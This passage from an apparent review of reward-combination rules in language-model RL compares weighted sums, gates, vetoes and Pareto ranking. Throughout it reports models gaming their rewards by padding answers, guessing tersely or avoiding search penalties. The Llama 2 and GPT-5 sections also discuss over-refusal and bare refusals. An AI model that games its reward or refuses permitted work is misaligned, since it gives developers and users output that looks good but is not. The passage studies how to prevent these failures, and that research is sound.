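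The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks over three training runs.

| Rule | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate on the same dependencies | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Soft rule | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The soft rule beat the sum on every benchmark, and the ranking stayed the same when the team used each benchmark's own grading procedure. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred the soft rule's answers in 73 percent of the pairs where they chose a winner. Marking random dependencies between criteria gave no gain, so the benefit came from marking the right ones.

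Lv and colleagues attribute the hard gate's poor result to noisy verdicts, because one mistaken failure can remove credit an answer should get. Their measurements suggest that this gate was also unusually strict. Even when the judge found both a criterion and its condition satisfied, the gate kept only 19 percent of the credit on average. Since 70 percent of the dependent criteria had a single condition, a gate that opened whenever the condition passed should have kept much more. Perhaps the gate required near-certain verdicts, or one failure early in a chain of criteria cut off everything after it. The experiment shows that a gate this strict can do worse than a sum, but a more lenient one might not.

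In the third row of the table, writing the conditions into the criteria and then adding up the scores as usual gave more than half of the soft rule's gain, which complicates the case for a new rule. A criterion such as "uses evidence, provided that the facts are right" already requires both evidence and correct facts, and the rest of the rubric can remain a sum.

Other designs apply the gate to only a few important criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, and otherwise uses the weighted sum. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, adds up positive criteria but removes the credit if the answer contains a listed mistake. Gating on a few criteria leaves fewer responses with no reward than requiring every criterion to hold.

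### All-or-nothing rewards and pass rates

When programs can check every requirement, researchers can compare the AND rule with an equal-weight sum without relying on a judge. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes this as a choice between sparse rewards under the AND rule and ambiguous rewards under the sum, since responses that satisfy different requirements can have the same pass rate.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on programming problems. This team is different from those behind the two-reward model and the length experiments. Yamashita and colleagues made the same comparison on programming, instruction following and mathematics with added instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every requirement, and its last column shows Yamashita and colleagues' own method.

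| Task and model | All-or-nothing | Pass rate | Pareto ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition programming, DeepSeek 7B | 40.6 | 40.9 | – |
| Competition programming, Qwen3 4B | 46.4 | 44.2 | – |
| Competition programming, Qwen2.5 7B | 22.9 | 22.8 | – |
| Short programs (MBPP), Qwen3 0.6B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| Short programs (MBPP), Qwen3 4B | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| One to five instructions (IFM5), Qwen3 4B | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
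| Varied instructions (MulDimIF), Qwen3 4B | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Math with instructions, Qwen3 0.6B, no written reasoning | 20.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Math with instructions, Qwen3 0.6B, with written reasoning | 22.6 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

In most rows, the all-or-nothing reward and the pass rate are within about a point of each other. The signal lost under the AND rule did not prevent learning here, probably because the starting models already met all the requirements often enough on many prompts. Before training, for example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model passed every test on 62 percent of the MBPP problems.

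Li, Liu and colleagues examined why partial credit did not help more. It provided more information, since 47 percent of the scores in informative groups lay strictly between 0 and 1, and the DeepSeek model learned faster at first. But a program that passes many tests is not necessarily close to correct. A brute-force shortcut may pass most tests and have no simple fix, while one small error may cause a nearly correct program to fail most of them. Rewards for partly correct programs therefore pushed the model in different directions, and the effects tended to cancel. With 16 attempts per problem, the models trained with all-or-nothing rewards solved about 2 percentage points more of the problems in all four of the team's comparisons.

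The team also tried a weighted sum that gave harder tests more weight. With this reward, the DeepSeek model solved 40.4 percent of problems in one attempt. It solved 40.6 percent when it trained on the pass rate for the first third of the run and the all-or-nothing reward after that. Neither approach changed the result. Yamashita and colleagues discuss weighted sums but did not train on one with chosen weights. The closest they came was GDPO, which normalizes each check separately and so gives more influence to checks on which responses rarely differ. With GDPO, the smallest model scored 36.5 percent on MBPP, lower than with either simpler reward.

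The mathematics results show the drawbacks of both letting one criterion make up for another and using sparse rewards. Without written reasoning, the pass-rate model followed all the instructions on 76.0 percent of problems, compared with 55.7 percent for the all-or-nothing model, but it gave fewer correct answers (27.1 percent compared with 31.4 percent). With written reasoning, the pass-rate model did better on both measures. Before training, only about 6 percent of responses were both correct and fully compliant, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given the model little to learn from.

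*AdvancedIF* (2025) used a judge model to check rubrics for complex instructions. An all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mix of the two. *AdvancedIF* suggests that the all-or-nothing reward matches how the benchmark counts success, and that the fractional reward may contain more noise from wrong verdicts. The first explanation is plausible. The second is less so, because one wrong verdict out of ten changes the fraction by only 0.1 but can change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0.

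Pareto ranking removes the need to choose between these rewards. One response ranks above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 ranks above one that passes only test 1, but neither is comparable to a program that passes only test 3. Training then raises the probability that the model's own scores agree with all of these rankings together. A response cannot make up for a failed check by passing a different one, but it can still earn credit for partial progress. On the small FizzBuzz task from the section on mathematical models, the pass rate succeeded in seven of 15 runs and the AND rule in none. Pareto ranking reached a 90 percent chance of a correct program in all 15, after about 100,000 samples.

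The ranking gave the best result in every row of the table where the team tested it, though some leads are small. It would be harder to use with a long rubric. If a model meets each criterion 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, one response ranks above the other in about 48 percent of pairs with five criteria. With 30 criteria, the share falls to less than 0.2 percent, and at most 5 percent of eight-response groups would contain a usable comparison.

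### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute reward hacking to rubrics that fail to penalize bad content, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing separate scores. One experiment in the latter paper tests both explanations by adding a single criterion to every medical rubric, which checks whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking.

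| Change to the weighted sum | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| One criterion added | 34.2 | 18.0 | 72.4 |
| Original criteria grouped | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| ProRubric with the criterion added | 43.1 | 22.6 | 77.7 |

By DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, adding the missing criterion to the rubric improved appropriateness almost as much as grouping did. The other two judges' scores showed a larger effect for grouping. The comparison favors the added criterion because it asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the evaluation. However, the training judge applied the added criterion badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, and judged 52 percent of the failures unjustified. The criterion might have been more effective with a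 more accurate judge.

The good result for one overall score does not show which of the two explanations is right, because a judge who rates the whole answer can mark it down for faults that the rubric never mentions. Editing the untrained model's answers to recommend a needless high-risk test raised the summed reward by only 0.3 points but lowered the overall score by 4.5, although both used the same criteria. Overall scoring had in effect supplied a criterion missing from the rubric, whereas ProRubric's failure clauses state such criteria explicitly.

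Grouping the original criteria gives the clearest evidence about the effect of adding up scores, but the edits used to test it also cast doubt on how grouping helped. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points and left the grouped reward about the same (−0.3), so grouping removed the reward for padding. Deleting the most important advice lowered the two rewards by almost the same small amount, 0.9 and 0.8 points. If grouping worked mainly by preventing an answer from making up for a missed decision, this deletion should have lowered the grouped reward much more. Most answers probably failed the relevant group already, so the deletion could not lower their score for that group.

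The two explanations therefore overlap. Padding raises the reward when each mention earns separate credit and nothing in the rubric penalizes excess. Requiring criteria to be met together can change that, and so can a suitable penalty. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the sum but tries to make padding less reliable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template doesn't always earn the same rewards. In medicine, grouping produced the larger gain under two of the three judges, which somewhat favors the additive explanation. In science, grouping recovered little and rewriting the criteria with failure clauses recovered more, so the rubric's content seems to matter more there.

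## Reports from working training runs

A team building a working system usually changes several things at once when a run goes wrong, so developers' reports rarely isolate the effect of the rule for combining scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by contrast, kept the criteria and the training algorithm fixed and varied only that rule. Developers' reports are still useful because they show failures in rewards nobody designed to be exploited, and which rules are practical at full scale.

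### A search agent with five rewards

Verma's search agent is the most detailed case. The model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Training on correctness alone leveled off after about 2,000 steps, so Verma switched to the five-part weighted sum. The training score then rose while accuracy fell.

Verma describes the model as searching a lot to collect the easy rewards. But at step 1,000 it made about one search per question and had a grounding score of about 88 percent, which looks more like avoiding the penalties on searches. Some of the test questions need two or three searches, so searching this little could itself have lowered accuracy.

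By step 1,302 the training score had also collapsed, and responses were hitting the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that the structure of the reward was at fault and that changing the weights would only have moved the exploit elsewhere.

The second collapse is good evidence that the length limit was not the cause, but it does not test the weights. If the four auxiliary terms together can differ by at most 0.1 between two responses, they cannot make up for a loss of more than 0.1 in the correctness score. Group normalization can cancel the effect of small weights on hard prompts when it divides by the standard deviation, but Verma had earlier removed that division. If that setting carried over, smaller weights would have kept their effect. The chapters on this reward include no search over weights.

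### The gate and its ablations

Verma then put the four auxiliary terms behind the soft gate and reports that the hacking stopped. The final design also included Clip-Cov, a method that limits the updates that most narrow the range of responses a model tries. Four further runs each changed one part of this design:

| Change to the final design | Verma's verdict |
|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | Collapsed into repeated searches, stopped near step 600 |
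| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse or declined |
| Gate of constant strength | Worst of the four |
| No Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy swung up and down |

Training with the plain sum did not collapse in the ablations, although it had in the original run. This is probably because of Clip-Cov, which Verma seems to have added after the first collapse. Verma interprets the ablations as showing that gating improves training quality but isn't needed to prevent collapse. This is a weaker claim than that the gate ended the hacking.

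The result for the constant gate is hard to interpret. If its strength was the same for right and wrong answers, it was a second weighted sum with different weights, not a gate. Its poor result would then show that the weights matter, contrary to the argument that changing them doesn't help.

The ablation chapter gives these verdicts without scores or the number of seeds. The runs that removed individual auxiliary rewards were incomplete. One ran out of memory at about step 618, another paused at about step 250, and a third had not started. A later table in the book lists the search agent as a success for a "hard" gate, although the reward formula is soft.

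The gated agent's accuracy is also uncertain. It scored 66.7 percent on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but 55.6 and 44.0 percent in two later tests with 500 questions. Its averages across all the question sets in those two larger tests were 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma treats the difference as unresolved. The plain-sum agent averaged 26.8 percent at step 500, which is between those two results, and had fallen to 19.9 percent by step 1,000, which is below both. The gated agent may therefore have been no more accurate than the plain-sum agent would have been if Verma had stopped training early. The gated agent needed early stopping as well, since its accuracy also peaked and then declined.

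Even the higher average would need many repeated runs to confirm. For a two-sided 5 percent significance test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, Verma gives

runs per version ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect. With Verma's figure of 5 points for σ, confirming a lead of 4 points would take about 25 runs of each version.

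Some of the project's largest gains came from changes unrelated to the reward. Letting the agent take four turns per question raised accuracy on multi-step questions by about 15 points. Verma also compares the gated agent with Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter search agent. Verma's agent scored higher on two of six question sets but lower on average, at 28.2 percent compared with 33.9. Two of its scores, 61.1 percent on TriviaQA and 33.3 percent on Natural Questions, match those Verma reports for a run that tested a better description of the search tool, so the comparison may not show the effect of the gate.

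Verma also tried normalizing each of the five rewards separately, much as Liu and colleagues do. None of the four versions outperformed the gated reward, and one that included gating ran out of memory near step 213 before learning anything. Verma attributes this to the auxiliary rewards, which tended to move together, and says that giving each reward equal spread diluted the signal from correctness. Liu and colleagues had good results with two rewards, where correctness makes up a larger share of the total.

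### Which rewards to leave outside the gate

Verma warns that a gate stops working when almost no answer is correct, because it then withholds every auxiliary reward. For agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends dividing the rewards into three kinds:

- Rewards for valid commands and safe behavior, and penalties for repeating an action, always count.
- Rewards for progress count once a program confirms the result, such as correct values in the form.
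- Rewards for efficiency count only after confirmed progress or success.

According to this advice, the search agent's penalty for malformed commands should have stayed outside its gate. The chapter includes no experiment comparing this arrangement with a full gate.

*Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), which trains models in specialist fields such as law and medicine, takes a similar approach to format. It adds together rewards for format, a correct answer, and reasoning. The reasoning reward is the share of checks that the reasoning passes, and it counts only if the answer is correct. The format reward always counts, so in a group with no correct answers, a well-formatted wrong answer still scores highest. Verma saw the format reward rise in mathematics training while accuracy stayed at zero, and recommends gating format in that situation. Whether to gate a format reward may depend on how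 much trouble the model has producing usable output.

### Meta's safety override

The override in *Llama 2* is an example from a released model. Meta used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, partly because the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. Meta describes the override as part of PPO training, which it added only after the fourth of five versions. It trained earlier versions on the highest-scoring of several sampled responses.

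After choosing which score counts, Meta converts it from the 0-to-1 scale with the logit function, log(R/(1 − R)), and standardizes the result. The aim was to stabilize training and balance the reward against the KL penalty. Neither step changes the order of the scores, so the override can still rank an unsafe response above a safe one. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt have these scores:

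| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 (safety) |
| Safe but unhelpful | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 (helpfulness) |

The unsafe response earns more because the rule compares a safety score with a helpfulness score as if they were on the same scale. This can happen only when the safe response has a helpfulness score below 0.15, as an unnecessary refusal might. It can't happen on tagged prompts, where the reward is the safety score for every response.

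Meta's experiments on safety training varied the data and kept the rule for combining rewards the same. In one, Meta trained six versions of a model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples, and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety samples. More safety data raised the average safety score and left average helpfulness unchanged, as measured by Meta's own reward models. The model also refused legitimate requests more often. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 percent, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

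Meta saw no sign that its reward models' scores were diverging from those of a more general reward model. The override is only one possible reason. Meta credits the KL penalty with reducing reward hacking and suggests that repeatedly updating the models may have helped. It also stopped PPO early, based on results for held-out prompts. Without a comparison run trained on a weighted sum of the same two reward models' scores, we can't tell how much the override contributed.

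### Multiplying helpfulness by safety in GPT-5

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for safety-related prompts:

R = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. (This is not the team behind the adaptive weights.) A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy has s = 0, a minor one falls in between, and a fully compliant response has s = 1. The helpfulness score also rewards safe alternatives and well-explained refusals, so a model can earn a high reward without giving the user exactly what they asked for.

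The table compares this product with two weighted sums, using made-up scores for four responses to a risky request:

| Response | h | s | Product | Sum, equal weights | Sum, 0.3 helpfulness, 0.7 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Full answer, minor violation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
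| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The product and the equal sum rank the four responses in the same order. The product gives the bare refusal much less reward relative to the others, which discourages a model from refusing by habit, but it still lets helpfulness make up for a minor violation. The sum that favors safety ranks both refusals above the response with the minor violation, but it also gives a bare refusal a high reward. Which is better depends on how serious the minor violations are.

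Yuan and colleagues compared the new method with training that rewards correct refusals, not with a weighted sum. In a controlled experiment, they trained one model with each method, using the same architecture and amount of safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other on clearly benign or malicious ones. It was also more helpful, although the helpfulness score covers only responses that the grader judged safe.

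The new method changed more than the reward formula. Before reinforcement learning, it used examples to teach the model to choose between a full answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It also changed what the reward counts as helpful. A weighted sum with the same examples and helpfulness scores might have achieved much of the gain. OpenAI's earlier Rule Based Rewards used a weighted sum with fitted weights and lost little helpfulness, so the company's switch to multiplying scores does not show that sums had failed.

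### Vetoes and ready-made gates

A veto is a gate on the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) revises its rubrics over time and adds criteria that forbid particular exploits. It then multiplies the usual rubric reward by the verdict on each of these criteria:

R = rubric reward × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

where each s is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. *CARE* describes the veto as making hacking categorically unprofitable, but that holds only for exploits that the criteria cover and the judge recognizes. Mistaken failures also become more costly as vetoes accumulate. If a judge wrongly fails a good response on each of four such criteria 5 percent of the time, independently, about 19 percent of good responses lose everything. *CARE* cites two earlier rubric methods, from 2025 and 2026, in which similar vetoes worked well.

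Gates have also become standard parts of training software. *Rubrics*, a guide to OpenEnv, a toolkit for building training environments, describes a hard gate, a weighted sum and a sequence of checks that stops at the first zero. In one example, a program must compile to receive a reward, which is 0.7 times the share of tests it passes plus 0.3 times a style score. The style score is 1 for tidy spacing and 0.6 otherwise.

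This gate checks only whether the program compiles, so style can still make up for failed tests. A tidy program that compiles but fails every test scores 0.30, while an untidy one that passes a tenth of the tests scores 0.25. Another example in the guide prevents this by also requiring a program to pass at least half the tests.

OpenEnv recommends the sequence partly because it avoids running slow tests or paying for a judge model once a program has failed. A developer may therefore choose a gate to save computing time, whether or not it reduces reward hacking.

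## Why the studies reach different conclusions

A gate's advantage over an equally weighted sum ranges from zero in one of Liu and colleagues' length experiments to 86 percentage points of pass@4 in Li and colleagues' test with the reward for negative answers. Much of this range comes from the design of these controlled experiments, which differ from one another in several ways at once, as developers' training runs do.

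The table lists the main design choices, with a dash where there is no seed count. Leng and colleagues apply the three weightings to rewards that are already gated.

| Study | Rule tested | Weightings of the sum | Weights chosen on the outcome? | Reward scaling | Seeds | Outcome measure | Runs matched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Anchored gate, AND rule | 2 (5 in one test) | No | Mostly normalized after summing | – | Held-out correctness | 500 steps |
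| Liu and colleagues | Anchored gate | 4 | No, all reported | Normalized before or after summing | – (5 for tool calls) | Test accuracy and length | 500 steps |
| Leng and colleagues | Constraints on gated rewards | 3 | No, all reported | Mostly normalized before summing | – | 15 benchmarks | 300 steps |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Grouped criteria | 2 | No | Normalized after summing | 3 | Physicians' criteria, applied by a model | 300 steps |
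| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Inada-inspired transformation | 1 | No | Raw scores | – | 27-billion-parameter judge | Same training settings |
| Wang and colleagues | Log-sigmoid sum | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes | Raw scores | – | Larger reward model | Distance |
| Coste and colleagues | Minimum, variance penalty | 1 (equal) | No, only the KL penalty | Raw scores | 3 | Gold reward model | Steps, plotted by distance |

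### How thoroughly each team tuned the sum

Of the teams in the table, only Wang and colleagues chose the weighted sum's weights based on results after training. Their log-sigmoid sum still beat the weighted sum, so badly chosen weights cannot explain every gain, although the cap on each reward may explain part of this gain.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried 24 settings of their transformation and kept the one with the highest average win rate on validation prompts, but they trained the sum with only one setting. Some training runs produce better models by chance, and those models also do better on new prompts. The best of 24 runs would therefore tend to beat a single run even if the transformation did nothing.

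Liu and colleagues reported every weight they tried, so we can compare the best gate with the best weighted sum. Average accuracy was 1.8 points higher with the gate under GRPO, and 1.9 points higher when training normalized each reward separately. But the models trained with the gate also broke the length limit about nine times as often.

Li and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the auxiliary reward without a gate. One was the 0.9/0.1 weighted sum. The other, adapted from Rubric Dropout, left the auxiliary reward out of a random half of the groups. Both methods worked in the mathematics test that paired the larger model with the reward for negative answers, and both failed in the other three main mathematics tests. Without a gate, the choice of model and auxiliary reward seems to have mattered more than the method of weakening that reward.

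### Token limits, filtering and chance

The brevity experiments by Li et al. and Liu et al. were similar. Both teams trained models on mathematics with GRPO for 500 steps, checked answers against known solutions, and used a gate that rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With equal weights, single-attempt accuracy was 23 points higher with the gate than with the weighted sum on Li et al.'s 4-billion-parameter model, but no higher on Liu et al.'s 7-billion-parameter model.

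The token limit is a likely reason. It was 512 tokens in the first case and 8,000 in the second. Li and colleagues measured how much such a limit matters for their 30-billion-parameter model before training:

- With 512 tokens, it solved 5.0 percent of the problems, and the limit cut off 92 percent of its responses.
- With 4,096 tokens, it solved 54.4 percent.
- With 8,192 tokens, it solved 67.8 percent.

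If all the problems were equally hard, about a third of eight-response groups would contain a correct answer at the lowest token limit, and nearly all would at 4,096 tokens. Keeping auxiliary weights small only helps in groups that contain a correct answer, so a tight limit can cause a weighted sum to fail when it would otherwise work.

Liu and colleagues also used dynamic sampling, which in its original form, as part of the DAPO training recipe, discards prompts on which all the answers are correct or all are wrong. If they filtered on correctness, they removed the groups in which a wrong but brief answer gets a full-strength advantage. Many of those groups would have stayed in if they filtered on the total reward instead. The filter could therefore account for some of the weighted sum's good results, and a comparison with and without it would take little compute.

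Chance also affects which runs collapse. On yes-or-no rewards, the log-sigmoid sum gives exactly the same advantages as the equal sum. Li and colleagues ran both as a check, and the results agreed closely in most settings. But with the brevity reward on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy stayed between 55 and 62 percent under the equal sum, while under the log-sigmoid sum the model fell to giving bare guesses, with accuracy of 26 to 29 percent. This difference most likely comes from random variation between runs. When a model already solves about half its problems, a single run may not show whether a sum is safe.

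In a milder example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the grouped reward scored 3.5 and 5.6 points below the weighted sum on two seeds and 6.6 points above it on a third. The test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Three seeds were enough to show that the gap was unreliable, but most of the studies in the table don't report how many seeds they used.

Run length also affects what a study finds. When Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the equally weighted sum of rewards, its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps, so a run that ended before then would not have shown the decline.

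### Whether correctness alone earns anything

The AND rule and the anchored gate are two ends of one scale. Under the gate, a correct but long answer earns 1/(1 + λ), which approaches zero as λ grows. The results for the smaller Qwen model with the brevity reward show what happens along this scale:

- At λ = 0.25, a correct but long answer earned 0.8, and the model's accuracy was 26.2 percent.
- At λ = 1, it earned 0.5, and accuracy was 28.2 percent.
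- At λ = 4, it earned 0.2, and accuracy was 25.4 percent.
- Under the AND rule, it earned nothing, and accuracy was 12.5 percent.

Cutting the reward for correctness from 0.8 to 0.2 had little effect, but removing it halved accuracy. Group normalization explains this. If a group contains long correct answers and failures but no short correct answer, any positive reward for correctness produces the same advantages after normalization. A small reward for correctness is therefore enough, but the same effect makes even a small weight on brevity dangerous.

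This helps explain why the programming studies had different results, with the AND rule doing about as well as the pass rate. The models in those studies already passed every test often enough to learn from the AND rule, and they had no auxiliary reward that a worthless program could easily earn.

A gate can also be open too often. In 16 percent of the groups near the end of the mathematics training that Leng and colleagues analyzed, every answer was correct, so length alone determined how the answers ranked. Studies will therefore tend to show the gate's benefits when the problems are hard and its drawbacks when they are easy.

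### How reliable the gating reward is

A gate depends heavily on the accuracy of the reward that controls it. Suppose a checker wrongly fails an answer that is both correct and brief. The answer's reward falls from 1 to 0 under the gate, from 1 to 0.5 under an equal sum, and from 1 to 0.1 under a sum that weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1. Noisy judges are therefore a reason to doubt gates only when the alternative is a fairly even weighting, because a sum that strongly favors correctness loses nearly as much reward as the gate does.

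Gates generally do best when a program checks the answers. When Lv and colleagues applied a hard gate to a judge's verdicts, it did worse than a sum. The writing experiments by Leng and colleagues, in which a judge model controlled the gate, are also harder to interpret than their mathematics experiments.

Li and colleagues propose choosing the gating reward by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the model least, measured in KL divergence per token. This method selected correctness in every setting they tried. The divergence has to be measured on text from the trained model. Measured on the starting model's text, brevity appeared to move the larger Qwen model less than correctness did (0.15 compared with 0.68), so the method would have selected brevity. The starting model almost never writes bare guesses, so its text gives little sign that the trained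 model has picked up the habit.

Every test of this method paired a reliable correctness check with an easily exploited reward. The team warns that a reward can cause little drift and still be untrustworthy. For example, training with a judge that prefers confident prose might change the model very little, but the judge could still be a poor choice for the gate.

### Normalizing before or after adding

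Separate normalization helped a lot in one study but not in another. It raised accuracy under the equal sum from 37.5 to 52.5 percent with the adaptive-weight team's three rewards. When Li and colleagues used it with the brevity reward, accuracy was 13.7 percent on the smaller model and 20.2 percent on the larger, about the same as under the ordinary equal sum. Leng and colleagues found only small differences between the two orders of normalization, and neither was consistently better.

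The difference may be explained by the two-reward model, in which separate normalization can protect the primary reward only if enough responses earn both rewards. The required share rises quickly as the task gets harder, from 9 percent when 95 percent of other attempts succeed to 18 percent at 90 percent and 49 percent at 80 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the starting Qwen models' responses were both correct and under 200 tokens. The adaptive-weight study used a much more lenient length reward, which correct answers could usually earn too.

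Stated weights are hard to compare when rewards have different scales. In the tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. The two rewards had nominally equal weights, but correctness could change the total six times as much as format could. This may partly explain why the model learned no formatting when the team removed the division by the standard deviation. The problem is worse with reward models because their scores have no fixed range.

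### A real goal or a shortcut

An auxiliary reward can represent something the developer wants or only imitate a flaw in the grader. Li and colleagues tested both kinds with the same models, data and training budget. With a gate, adding a reward for negative answers, which is only a shortcut, did not reduce accuracy, but adding a reward for brevity, which developers may want, lowered it by a few points. A study that tests only a shortcut will therefore make the gate appear to have no drawback, because the model loses nothing useful by ignoring the shortcut.

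The team also combined both auxiliary rewards with correctness. When all three were summed with equal weights, the models learned to be brief and then to give negative answers, and accuracy fell below 2 percent. When both auxiliary rewards were gated, the smaller model kept 82 percent of the accuracy it reached when trained on correctness alone, and the larger kept 90 percent. Both models became briefer without giving more negative answers.

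Strict priority for the primary reward can be a mistake when the auxiliary reward is a real goal. Leng and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their order constraint, under which even a tiny lead on the primary reward outranks any difference on the auxiliary one. A developer might accept a slightly lower rubric score for a much better piece of writing.

### The precedent from multi-task learning

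Researchers have had a similar argument about multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. Each task has a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the simplest approach is to add the losses. Many teams proposed specialized optimizers to handle conflicts between tasks, often by computing a separate update for each task and combining them.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested these optimizers against a plain, unweighted sum trained with the regularization and stabilization techniques that are standard for single tasks. The sum matched or beat the specialized optimizers on popular benchmarks in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The paper's analysis suggests that many of the optimizers work partly as regularizers, which would explain why ordinary regularization did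 as well.

Later that year, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues at Google (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared specialized optimizers with weighted averages of the losses in large experiments on language and vision tasks. The specialized optimizers did not improve on what ordinary training could achieve. The team also described common training mistakes that can make comparisons misleading.

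Only the Google study is about choosing weights. Kurin and colleagues kept the weights equal, so their result is about training the baseline properly. That also matters for reward hacking. For example, a gate may seem to help because it limits how far the model moves, when a stronger KL penalty on the weighted sum would do the same. But a stronger penalty is not always a good substitute. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that raising the penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning.

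Leng and colleagues also found that existing specialized methods add little. They tested five that change how training normalizes, weights or filters rewards but treat gated rewards like any others. None changed the average score over 15 benchmarks by more than three points compared with ordinary separate normalization. The team's own constraints, which change what can earn the gated rewards, raised the average by more than four points.

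But the multi-task results do not show that a tuned sum will match a gate. Unlike a specialized optimizer, which changes how training pursues a set of tasks, a gate changes what earns a reward. The losses in multi-task learning also measure the same tasks on which experimenters judge the network, so these experiments did not test reward hacking, which arises when the reward and the goal diverge.

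### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Weighted sums also have a theoretical limit. An outcome is Pareto optimal if improving it on any goal would make it worse on another, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) repeats the classical finding that changing the weights can reach only the convex part of the front, so no weights select the outcomes where the front curves inward.

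Suppose a developer can choose among three models:

| Model | Correct | Brief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Guesser | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Compromise | 45% | 45% | 45% |

A weighted sum never selects the compromise, even though neither the reasoner nor the guesser beats it on both correctness and brevity. With any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 0.45, and at least one of the other two scores 0.5 or more.

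Xin and colleagues had cited theory for the convex case, in which varying the weights on the objectives covers the whole Pareto front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) argues that this theory does not apply to modern networks. It proves that even a two-layer linear network, one of the simplest non-convex cases, can have Pareto-optimal results that no choice of these weights can reach. The paper does not dispute that weighted sums work well in practice, and calls for a new theory to explain why.

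The limit applies differently to language models because their responses are random. A model that reasons half the time and guesses half the time is correct on 50 percent of responses and brief on 50 percent, which beats the compromise on both averages. If training could produce any such mixture, the front for average rewards would have no dip. But only 10 percent of the mixture's responses are both correct and brief, compared with 45 percent of the compromise's. A developer who wants short correct answers should prefer the compromise, but a sum of the two averages does not depend on how often the two properties occur together.

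The anchored gate does take account of it. For yes-or-no rewards, it ranks models by

average of P + λ · average of (P × A)

where the second average is the share of responses that are both correct and brief. With these figures, the gate selects the compromise once λ exceeds about 1.3. The formula is itself a weighted sum, but of correctness and joint success instead of correctness and brevity. So the choice between a gate and a sum is partly a choice of what to add up.

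The example also shows why the results of a sum can change abruptly. The guesser scores higher when the weight on correctness is below 0.5, and the reasoner does when it is above. No weight makes a particular mixture of the two the single best choice, but with a KL penalty, the best model shifts gradually as the weights change. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs, and neither did *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so these studies tested sums under conditions that favor extreme outcomes.

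### Judges and benchmarks that miss the difference

A judge with the same preferences as the training reward can hide damage. One judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Doubao-lite, came from the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward. Doubao-lite scored the grouped reward 6.1 points higher than the sum on appropriateness, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another family, scored it 10.8 points higher.

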